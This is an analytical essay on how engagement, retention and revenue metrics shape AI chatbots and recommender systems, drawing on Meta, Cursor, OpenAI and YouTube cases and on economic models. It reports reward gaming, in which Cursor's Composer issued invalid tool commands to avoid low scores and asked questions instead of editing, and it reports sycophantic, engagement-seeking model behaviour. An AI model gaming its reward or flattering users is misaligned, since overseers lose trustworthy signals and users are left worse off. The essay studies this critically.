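# Commercial engagement and revenue metrics as a selection target for AI agents

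## The claim and the three routes from a metric to a model

Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and other AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) record how long people use them, whether they come back, which answers they like and what they pay. These measurements can influence how the next version behaves. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot to write answers that users would mark with a heart. In a live test, the version trained most heavily for this received 28% more hearts than a version without that training. But its helpfulness score had dropped by 16%, and it had begun saying goodbye to people who were not leaving.

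Commercial selection is any process in which a commercial metric determines which AI behaviour a company reinforces, releases or keeps on the market. Some of these metrics measure engagement, such as minutes watched, messages sent or days active. Others measure revenue or retention, which is the share of users still using a product a set number of days after they first tried it. The worry is that commercial selection would, given time, produce AI agents whose goals centre on engagement, users' dependence or revenue. User welfare, meaning how well the user's life goes as judged by their considered preferences or measured well-being, would come second. The argument for this has four premises.

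1. Commercial metrics select AI behaviour. Companies use them to decide what a model learns or which model ships, with enough force to matter.
2. The metrics depart from user welfare. Some behaviour raises the numbers and leaves the user worse off.
3. The selected behaviour hardens into goals. The system comes to steer towards engagement or revenue, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.
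4. Nothing stronger pulls the other way. Safety training, law, reputation and departing customers do not cancel the pressure.

The first, second and fourth premises are enough to explain a chatbot that flatters people and wastes their evenings. The third is needed to show that the chatbot is an agent with aims of its own. This matters in practice because a company can train away a flattering phrase once somebody notices it, but an agent that steers towards keeping its users could find another way to keep them. The fourth premise is a comparison between pressures, so it may be true of a companion app and false of a coding tool that firms buy for their staff.

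### Rewards, tests and proxies

A language model starts as a network that predicts text, and developers then train it to be an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence for ChatGPT, which is to tune the model on example answers and then run reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The algorithm has no access to the reason an answer scored well, so it reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, including features the score's designers never considered.

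People cannot rate millions of answers by hand, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating. Meta's reward model estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples from real conversations, a tenth of them with hearts, although in ordinary use only about one message in a thousand gets one. They then trained the chatbot against a weighted mixture of three reward models. The helpfulness and safety models, both trained on the judgements of paid annotators, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The model that predicts hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

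The team tested whether the training had worked on real people with an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the metrics. Because the groups are random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the versions themselves. Each of Meta's three versions answered at least a million prompts. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. Because hearts are rare, this estimate was imprecise even in a test of this size, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%.

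Meta used hearts as a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the thing they want. Han and colleagues chose hearts because, of the three signals they compared, hearts had the strongest positive link with retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of being active in the second week. The reward model stood in for hearts, which stood in for satisfaction and return visits, and none of these is the same as the user's life going well.

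Goodhart's law is the observation that once people optimise a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they care about. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. A high score can come from the quality people hoped to measure or from anything else that raises the score. While nobody is optimising the score, the two often occur together, so the score is informative. Optimising it then favours whichever is easier to change.

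The result of optimising a commercial metric depends on incidental features of the metric, and it need not be a clingy product. Meta's team picked heart reactions as a training signal partly because they were linked with people coming back, but the result was a chatbot that kept trying to end the conversation. People often leave a heart as a conversation winds down, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Training made the word more common, from 0.72% of the baseline's answers to 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the worst conversations, the aggressive version repeatedly answered gibberish with a farewell.

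The repeated goodbye looks like a habit, a response that certain situations trigger because training rewarded it in them. The third premise requires a goal, which is an outcome that a system pursues by different means in different situations, including ones unlike its training. One way to tell a habit from a goal is to block the usual means and see whether the system finds another.

In practice the distinction can be hard to draw. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer, the coding agent in the code editor Cursor, learned two ways to avoid low scores. The developers discarded any attempt that included an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits,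 because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell steeply until the developers changed the reward.

Two unrelated habits, each reinforced by its own loophole, could explain Composer's observed behavior. Jackson and colleagues instead describe it as if Composer intended to avoid bad marks and had two ways of doing so. The explanation based on separate habits assumes less, and nothing in their account rules it out.

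### Three routes

A commercial metric can reach a model's behaviour by three routes, which differ a great deal in speed and precision.

| Route | Who chooses | How often | What one choice acts on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the metric | An algorithm, following a reward that developers designed | Thousands of steps in a run; a new version within hours at the fastest | A single answer, down to its wording |
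| Release selection | Managers and engineers comparing finished versions | Every two or three months for major updates, more often for small changes | A whole version, with all its traits together |
| Market selection | Customers and investors, and the executives who respond to them | Over quarters and years | A whole product or firm |

Training on the metric is by far the most precise of the three routes. Meta's run took on the order of 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, and for each example the procedure picked the best of four candidate answers. It therefore made roughly a million choices in a day or two of computing. Hearts influenced some of them, and helpfulness and safety influenced the rest. Cursor trains Composer continuously. Its software collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights, and releases the new version after it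 passes a set of automatic checks. The whole cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, its code-completion feature, Cursor says it takes an hour and a half to two hours to release a version and gather data for the next step.

Speed of this kind does no harm by itself. An A/B test of Composer 1.5 after real-time training found that 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Both measures are close to what a programmer wants. Training on user behaviour also led to a new Tab model that interrupted people less. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

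Jackson and colleagues go further and argue that relying on real users guards against reward hacking, because fooling people with work to finish is harder than gaming a benchmark. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The argument depends on that condition, which real users don't guarantee. Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions from real users, and it learned to say goodbye because goodbyes drew hearts.

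Good incentives may not be enough either. Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, analyse a stylised mathematical model in which an AI system and its users have the same goal. Users adapt their behaviour to the system, their prompts convey only part of what they mean, and the developer keeps retraining on whatever has worked so far without trying alternatives. Because of this lack of exploration, the process has a positive probability of settling on an outcome worse than the best one available. Evidence that a retrained system serves its users poorly therefore doesn't necessarily show that its metric was bad.

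Retention is hard to train on. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals are much more difficult to model. Whether somebody returns next week depends on dozens of answers and on much that has nothing to do with the chatbot, so the algorithm cannot attribute a return to any one answer. Training mostly uses quick signals such as hearts, thumbs and accepted edits. Companies use return visits later, to compare finished versions.

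That comparison is release selection. According to OpenAI, engineers combine many adjustments into one candidate, run capability and safety tests, have in-house experts talk to it, and then give it to a small share of users. They compare thumbs up and down, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, received five major updates in its first year under this process.

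*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one round of selection in more detail, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the model, narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. The users preferred one version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released that version in April 2025 and withdrew it within days for sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant).

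Release selection also works on features unrelated to tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes the rollback of a component that sent each question to a suitable model, with harder questions going to slower "reasoning" models. A single unnamed source said that the router had reduced daily active users because some answers took minutes to arrive. The router also raised costs, because the share of free users reaching a reasoning model had risen from under 1% to 7%. Both the drop in usage and the rise in cost were reasons to remove the router, so it is unclear how much the usage figure alone influenced the decision.

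A reward model can be used for this second route as well as the first. Han and colleagues tested their heart predictor on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which they had trained directly for hearts. The predictor's average score for each version on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in A/B tests. They suggest using it to block releases that score badly, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. A predictor this accurate would let a company screen many candidates without showing any of them to users.

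Market selection is slower and much cruder. Firms and products that earn more grow, and those that earn less decline or copy the winners. A customer who switches chatbots is responding to price, speed, ability, habit and manner together, so whether the chatbot flatters has very little effect on the choice. Competition also does not always work against the user's interests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports a memo in which Sam Altman ordered a surge of work on improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising.

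The market probably has its largest effect through the metrics that managers choose. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A target like that gives everyone who compares two versions a reason to prefer the one that people open more often. The company has remained focused on growth since. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI* that weekly users had risen by 200 million in two months, to 1.2 billion.

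### Why A/B tests would select for retention

Release selection arguably pushes models towards retaining users, even if nobody at the company intends it. AI products change constantly, and the changes have side effects. Rewriting one line of the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation can alter how it handles every question, including ones the engineers never considered. New versions therefore differ in ways nobody planned.

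The company then keeps a change only if the metrics hold up in an A/B test. Retention and engagement probably count most, because they are closer to revenue and easier to measure than whether users achieved what they came for. Genuine improvement raises retention but is difficult. It is easier to make the model agree with users, end each answer with a question, guess instead of admitting ignorance, or recommend a paid upgrade when a free alternative exists elsewhere, and a test that measures only retention accepts all of these changes. Evolution also works through undirected variation followed by a filter. The process resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of one or zero, in which the algorithm updates the model after a success and does nothing after a failure.

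The step about which metrics count for most is an inference, because companies do not publish the weights they use. The public evidence fits it fairly well. Usage patterns are on OpenAI's list, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rate of daily or weekly return visits had become an important yardstick there by April 2025. A company spokesperson told them that OpenAI watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is a reasonable defence, since a useless product would not keep people for long, but it is incomplete because people also come back for other reasons.

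A proponent of the argument concedes that the pressure from A/B testing is weak. Each test determines only whether to ship a proposed change, which provides at most one bit of information. Choosing the best of four answers provides up to two bits, and Meta's training run involved about a million such choices. The proponent therefore did not expect A/B testing to have played a major part in shaping models by late 2025.

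The concession is right that one bit from a test cannot create a flattering personality from nothing. But if training has already produced a flattering version, one bit is enough to release it to every user. The damage depends on how the candidate versions differ, and a company that trains on user approval and then tests for it applies the same bias at both stages.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a company prepares five candidate versions for each release and ships the one with the highest engagement score. Nobody at the company measures sycophancy or wants more of it, but it correlates with engagement at 0.6 across the candidates. If engagement scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the best of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean. The expected rise in sycophancy is the correlation times that gain,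 0.6 × 1.16, or about 0.7 standard deviations.

If each release starts from the last winner and brings fresh variation of the same size, five releases add up to about 3.5 standard deviations. Among the original candidates, only about one in four thousand would have been that sycophantic. The total depends on how many candidates compete each time:

| How the company chooses | Engagement gain per release | Sycophancy gain per release | Sycophancy after five releases |
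| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One new version, shipped only if it beats the current one | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| Best of 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Best of 100, screened by a reward model that predicts perfectly | 2.51 | 1.50 | 7.5 |

Even in the one-bit case (top row), the drift is noticeable after five rounds. But these figures are in units of the spread between candidates, so if the candidates hardly differ in sycophancy, a drift of 3.5 units may still be too small for a user to notice. Noise in the tests would slow the drift. If half of the variation in measured engagement were chance, the rise per release would fall from 0.70 to about 0.49.

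The most doubtful assumption is that the correlation stays at 0.6. No company has published such a figure, and the correlation will probably fall as sycophancy grows, because even people who like a little warmth are put off by a lot of fawning. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that OpenAI has been cutting "teaser-style" phrasing from its GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models, and suggests from users' frustration that personality mistakes can drive people away as much as technical ones.

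If the correlation fell by 0.2 with each release, from 0.6 at the first to zero at the fourth, sycophancy would rise by about 1.4 standard deviations over three releases and then stop, because more flattery would no longer bring people back. That level of sycophancy could still be well above what is good for them.

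## Why engagement can rise while the user is worse off

The case for engagement metrics is that people go back to what serves them. People use chatbots by choice, and they know more about their own lives than a chatbot's maker does. If they use a new version more than the old one, they presumably get more out of it. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it infers what people prefer from what they choose. OpenAI's defence of return visits as a sign of usefulness relies on it, and so do recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees next. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), these systems treat clicks, likes and viewing time as proxies for what people value.

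The reasoning is often right. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalised rankings with a plain bestseller list. Users gained substantially from personalisation, though some gained more than others. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

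We can infer benefit from use only if four conditions hold. A person's preferences must be consistent, so that what she picks in the moment is what she would pick on reflection. She must know what she is getting. It must be easy for her to leave. And her use must not harm other people, or her own gain will overstate the total benefit. Inconsistent preferences alone can make the inference fail, even if the company only wants its users to be happy.

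### The impulsive self and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a company that wants to make its users as happy as possible but can observe only how long they stay.

In the model, a user moves through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control of her. The impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to the item in front of her. If the item appeals to it, she takes the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective self, "system 2", looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to stay whenever the impulsive self has lost interest. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four numbers then determine what happens:

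- *p*, the moreishness of the content: the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the next item follows automatically.
- *q*, its span: the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still has something to gain from continuing.
- *v*, the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- *W*, the value of whatever else she would do in the time one item takes.

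A visit has two stretches. At first she is still getting something from the feed. Her interest survives each item with probability *q*, so this stretch lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W* after subtracting what she gives up. Then she has had enough, but the impulsive self may carry on. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*, because she now gets nothing for her time. Adding the two stretches gives:

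engagement = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If a user's net utility would be negative, her reflective self foresees this and she stays away, so engagement and utility are both zero. Greater moreishness raises engagement and lowers utility. Greater span raises both, as long as an item is worth more than the alternative.

As an illustration, set *W* at 1 and start with content that has no moreishness, a span of 0.90 and a value of 2 per item. The company can then change the content in several ways:

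| Change to the content | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per visit | Net utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| It stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| It takes longer to deliver less per item | 0 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 20 | 6 |
| It is harder to put down | 0.91 | 0.90 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose three changes each double the length of a visit. All three would look equally successful in an A/B test on session length, even though one doubled what the user gained and another reduced it to zero.

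Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content available is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value per item. Their example of a long span with low value is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot could do the same by spreading an answer over five messages. It might also be moreish if it ended replies with a teaser or showed affection. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, although this correlation doesn't establish that the message was the cause.

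A company cannot simply avoid content that is hard to put down, because such content is often enjoyable too. Suppose that in the example above each increase in *p* raises *v* by the same amount. The user's net utility then rises until *p* reaches about 0.68, when a visit lasts 12 items and is worth 14.7 to her, and falls after that. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.95, where she stays for almost 30 items and her net utility is zero.

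Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* that a platform can offer. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content on the manifold is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. A coding assistant that people open to finish a task probably comes closer to meeting these conditions than a companion chatbot.

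### Sudden quitting

In the model, a company that keeps increasing moreishness gets longer visits until the user quits. In the example with a fixed value of 2 per item, a visit grows from 10 items to 14 when *p* is 0.8 and to 19 when *p* is 0.9. Just past 0.91, a visit would leave the user worse off than not visiting, so she stops coming. Each test up to that point would have shown an increase in engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

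Users can quit, which limits how far a company can raise engagement at their expense, but they quit only after losing everything they gained from the product. Real users also have different things to do with their time, so they would leave at different points, and the company would see longer visits from a shrinking group. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for that pattern, since a change that lengthens visits and drives some people away is probably a bad one.

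In the model, return visits are a better measure of what people want than minutes spent, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app, while the impulsive self can prolong the visit. This advantage shrinks if users arrive without making that decision, for instance through a video embedded in another site or, probably, through a notification.

A company might also find the point at which users burn out and keep them just short of it. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator of short-video users as a way to reduce addiction. Its discussion adds that, for adult users, the same tool could help design schedules that keep people coming back without burning them out. If companies can do that well, few users will quit abruptly, whether or not they are content.

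### Two feeds

Comparing the value a user gets with the time she spends makes the conflict easier to see. Suppose she gets 6 units of value from 20 minutes on feed A, and 3 units from 60 minutes on feed B. She could get 0.1 units a minute by doing something else.

A user spends 2 units of time on Feed A and ends up 4 units better off. With Feed B, she spends 6 units of time and ends up 3 units worse off. When the company replaces A with B, her engagement triples and her net value falls from +4 to −3.

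A user who foresaw this loss would never open feed B, so her engagement would be zero. Feed B gets more total minutes than feed A once more than a third of users fail to foresee the loss. If half of users fail to foresee it, B averages 30 minutes per user and A averages 20, but the average net value is −1.5 for B and +4 for A. If the metric is the number of people who open the feed, A scores higher as long as at least one user foresees the loss.

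### Users who do not foresee the harm

Naive users don't meet the condition about good information. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a profit-seeking platform would respond to them. The platform chooses how much of its feed to fill with harmful content, defined as content that keeps people on the platform longer and lowers their well-being. Rational users take the harm into account when they decide whether to join, but naive users ignore it and may even find the platform more attractive.

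A monopolist platform has two sensible choices. It can add harmful content until rational users are only just willing to stay, or it can let them leave and fill the feed entirely with harmful content. Letting them leave is more profitable if the extra revenue from naive users exceeds all the revenue rational users would have brought in. A few rational users therefore do not protect the rest. Even when the platform keeps the rational users, they are no better off than if they had never joined.

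In the model, competition does not always make users better off. When rational users are rare, the dominant platform fills its feed with harmful content and keeps the naive users. The rational ones move to a rival, which then adds harmful content until they too gain nothing, so everyone is as well off as under monopoly. If the dominant platform has a strong advantage, competition makes users better off when most of them are rational, but worse off when the share of rational users is intermediate. Rational users who can leave for a rival are harder to keep, so the dominant platform may choose to exploit the naive ones instead.

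These results depend on how many users are naive, which the model does not estimate. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that people pay little attention to how today's use forms tomorrow's habits and are partly unaware of their own lack of self-control. That makes them more aware than the naive users in the main version of the model, who see none of the harm.

Deception need not make a user worse off if she expects it. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional support chatbot that gains whenever a user talks to it, while the user gains only if she is in a bad emotional state. The chatbot sometimes signals that she is in a bad state when she is not. A rational user knows how far to trust the signal, so she talks to the chatbot more often and her expected payoff stays the same.

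The comparison there is with a chatbot that does not try to persuade her. Suppose the chance of a bad state is 0.3 and she would talk only if she thought it was at least 0.6. Her expected payoff is 0.42 both with the deceptive chatbot and without persuasion, but an honest signal would give her 0.54 under the same payoffs. The deception deprives her of that gain. A naive user, who takes every signal at face value, would get less than 0.42.

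### Leaving, steering and other people

The more someone uses a product, the harder it is to leave, even if she dislikes what it does to her evenings. Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut down on social media and found that they were still using it a little less six weeks after the payments stopped, which implies that heavy use now leads to heavier use later. If a person's friends are all on one platform, leaving also means missing what they do there.

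A user could instead stay and teach the algorithm what she wants. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates what that takes. The algorithm can offer a tempting item, which holds everyone for longer, or a rewarding one, which would leave some users better off. The user's reflective self controls only whether she engages, and her impulsive self controls how long she stays. To show the algorithm that she would be better off with rewarding items, she has to turn down tempting items she would have somewhat enjoyed and wait for better ones.

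This benefits her only if she plans far enough ahead. When other users' behaviour pushes the algorithm strongly towards the tempting item, she has to plan over more than *b*/(*b* − *a*) interactions, where *b* is her reward from the better item and *a* her reward from the tempting one. If *b* is 10, the threshold is 2 interactions when *a* is 5 and 10 interactions when *a* is 9. A user with a shorter horizon gives in, and the algorithm keeps showing her the tempting item. She therefore has to plan furthest ahead when the two items are nearly equally good, even though each tempting choice then loses her little.

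Giving users an easy way to object lowers the threshold. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 8, the tempting item holds the user twice as long, and the platform adds a "not interested" button that takes 1 unit of effort to press. The threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. An engineer who wants a quick answer has to work against a default that suits students who like long explanations, and a therapy chatbot may keep people talking by validating them while delaying their progress. The calculation assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows their strategies. It leaves out the time both sides would need to learn these things, so real users probably face a heavier burden.

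A user who is happy with her choice may still harm other people. Allcott and colleagues mention people who draw their friends into heavier use. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025), which proposes a tax on capturing attention, cites earlier work that treats online polarisation as a harm platforms do to society. With a chatbot, the person harmed may be the partner or colleague in a quarrel the user describes. An answer that takes the user's side can please her and harm the other person, who has no way to rate it.

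### Welfare, approval, satisfaction and revenue

Besides time, companies measure approval, satisfaction and revenue, and each can rise while the user ends up worse off. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a café. The chatbot praises the plan, and he gives the answer a thumbs-up. At the end of the month he says in a survey that he likes the product, and he renews his subscription. Two years later the café has closed, and he wishes someone had asked him about the rent. None of the company's metrics recorded the closure, though it affected his welfare.

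Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the usual training method creates this gap between engagement and users' welfare. Raters or users compare answers within a single conversation, so training rewards answers that please them immediately, which usually include answers that agree with them. Regret, progress towards a goal and better relationships show up days or weeks later, which makes them as hard to train on as retention, and companies rarely measure them.

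Approval can also understate how much a chatbot helps someone. Anderson and colleagues point to mentors and therapists, whom people trust partly because they will say unwelcome things. A chatbot that asked about the rent might have lost the man's thumbs-up but saved his money. Revenue also diverges from welfare because it depends on how the company charges. A company that charges per message earns more from long conversations, while one that sells a flat subscription earns more from whatever makes people renew.

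Kleinberg and colleagues define welfare by what the reflective self prefers, while Anderson and colleagues define it by how well an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over time. These standards can conflict. Someone might decide, after careful thought, to spend every evening with a chatbot character and still score lower on measures of well-being a year later. The product served that person by the first standard but may not have by the second.

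### The paternalism objection

A critic can object that this reasoning lets outsiders overrule people's choices. Someone has to decide that a user's plan to stop at ten o'clock reflects what they want better than their choice to keep going until midnight. The plan may not be the better guide, since plans can be too strict and people may tell a survey what sounds respectable. A company that cut back a popular product for its users' own good would be imposing on adults its own view of how to spend their time.

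Many users object to their own behaviour. Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020. More than half felt they used their phones too much, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. The researchers gave some participants an app for setting daily limits on social media. 89% used it without being paid to, and their social media use fell by 16% over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

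Anyone who accepts scrolling as evidence of what people want also has to accept paying for a limit as evidence that they want to scroll less. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people in the study would have used social media 31% less if they had had no problems with self-control.

The evidence does not justify treating all heavy use as a mistake. About 42% of participants wanted no change in their phone use, and most thought their phone made their life better. The researchers also helped participants set limits that matched their stated ideals, and they expect the limit feature alone would have had a smaller effect. They estimate American users' total loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year, which is less than even the low estimate of what a single platform is worth to those users.

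That comparison supports the critic less than it seems to, because the large surplus is the value of having the product at all. Companies use an A/B test to decide whether to make one more change to the product, and people might pay to avoid the extra minutes that the change adds. The product can therefore get worse for its users with each release and still be worth a lot to them.

To avoid paternalism, Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer a mode trained for long-term well-being that users can switch on. Users would pick a role for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges them, and the assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing. Users could overrule it at any time, which respects their authority but also lets them overrule it on impulse. The limits in the experiment took effect the next day, and people usually could not lift them immediately, which was presumably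 part of what they were paying for.

Regret is also an incomplete measure of harm. Asking users what they regret will probably catch overuse more reliably than sycophancy. People notice when they have lost an evening, but someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may never connect the decision to the flattery.

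## Recommender systems optimised for clicks and watch time

Companies were training software on engagement metrics years before they had chatbots. According to Brookings, YouTube's recommender system accounts for around 70% of all views on the site, so the metric it is optimised for affects most of what people watch there. YouTube has changed that metric several times, usually because the old one had started to reward unwanted results.

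### From views to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, his team cared about views above all. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), engineers trained the recommendation algorithm to maximise clicks, and views soared. The team then noticed that people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a video with a thumbnail of a punch and a title about a knockout, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and click on something else. Each disappointing video still counted as a view, so views rose partly because the recommendations were bad.

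On 15 March 2012, YouTube switched to ranking videos by watch time. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Creators called to say that the site must be broken, and one, whose videos Goodrow considered misleading, said he would have to go back to work. But just as many people kept visiting, and by May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier.

YouTube expected viewers, creators and its own business to gain together. It told creators, in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, that more watching was a sign of happier viewers and created more chances to earn revenue. It favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, and counted whatever people watched afterwards. At the time people watched over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million hours a day. By 2017 they watched a billion hours a day, according to *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender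 to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). More users and better phones probably explain a good part of that growth, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new metric.

Ranking videos by clicks failed because people did not know what they were getting when they clicked. Ranking by watch time mostly fixes this, since people stop watching a video that has misled them. It does not help viewers who know what the next video is but wish they could stop watching.

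### How the ranking model predicts watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system that Google trained on the new metric. The system uses two neural networks in sequence. The first picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, based on what the person has watched and searched for. The second scores each candidate, and the site shows the highest scorers.

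The scoring network has to predict how long a person will watch a video if YouTube shows it to them. Usually they won't watch it at all, because people ignore most of the videos on a page. To account for this, Covington and colleagues altered logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event such as a click. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of times people did not click. The altered version weights each click by the watch time that followed it and counts each non-click once.

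Suppose YouTube shows a video *N* times, people click on it *k* times, and click number *i* leads to *T*ᵢ minutes of watching. The model then learns

odds = Σ*T*ᵢ / (*N* − *k*)

The quantity YouTube wants is the average watch time per showing, with ignored showings counted as zero. That is E[*T*] = Σ*T*ᵢ / *N*. Writing *P* for the click rate *k*/*N* gives

odds = E[*T*] / (1 − *P*) ≈ E[*T*] × (1 + *P*)

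If people rarely click, *P* is close to zero and the odds are close to the expected watch time. The two fight videos show the difference from click ranking, with invented numbers:

| Video, shown 1,000 times | Clicks | Minutes per click | Click rate | Odds the model learns | Actual minutes per showing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man talking about the fight | 50 | 1 | 5% | 50/950 = 0.053 | 0.050 |
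| Footage of the fight | 20 | 5 | 2% | 100/980 = 0.102 | 0.100 |

A ranker trained on clicks puts the man in his living room first, but one trained on weighted clicks puts the footage first by about two to one.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* reports two simulations. With one click per thousand showings, the model's estimate matched the true average almost exactly. With a click on half of all showings, the estimate was 12.6, double the true average of 6.3, as predicted by the factor 1/(1 − *P*).

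Covington and colleagues also tested how much the weighting helped. They paired a video the user had clicked with one the user had ignored on the same page, and counted the clicked video's watch time as an error whenever the model scored the ignored video higher. Training with equal weights instead of watch-time weights increased this error by 4.1%.

The formula does not include user satisfaction, which Covington and colleagues say they rarely observe. YouTube had survey responses and thumbs ratings, but it trained the candidate network on completed watches because it had orders of magnitude more of them. It then tuned the final ranking formula through A/B tests that measured clicks, watch time and other engagement. YouTube therefore used engagement both to train its models and to choose which versions to release.

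The engineers also ran into a smaller proxy problem. They trained the candidate network to predict which video a person would watch next. Someone who has just searched for Taylor Swift will probably pick a video from the search results, so a network given that search can predict well by copying the results page. Those results performed very poorly as homepage recommendations. The engineers fixed this by withholding the order of people's searches from the network.

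### Surveys and "quality"

Goodrow later gave himself as an example of what watch time misses. In a 2021 post for YouTube, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, he writes that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Most people never fill in the survey, so engineers trained a model to predict each viewer's answer, the same job a chatbot's reward model does. They check its predictions against real answers held out of training.

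A YouTube spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the recommendation algorithm had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that the company later introduced two more internal metrics, total time on the site (including time spent on comments) and "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. YouTube had not decided how to calculate quality watch time, although people familiar with the plans said the new metrics already affected search results, advertising and payments to creators.

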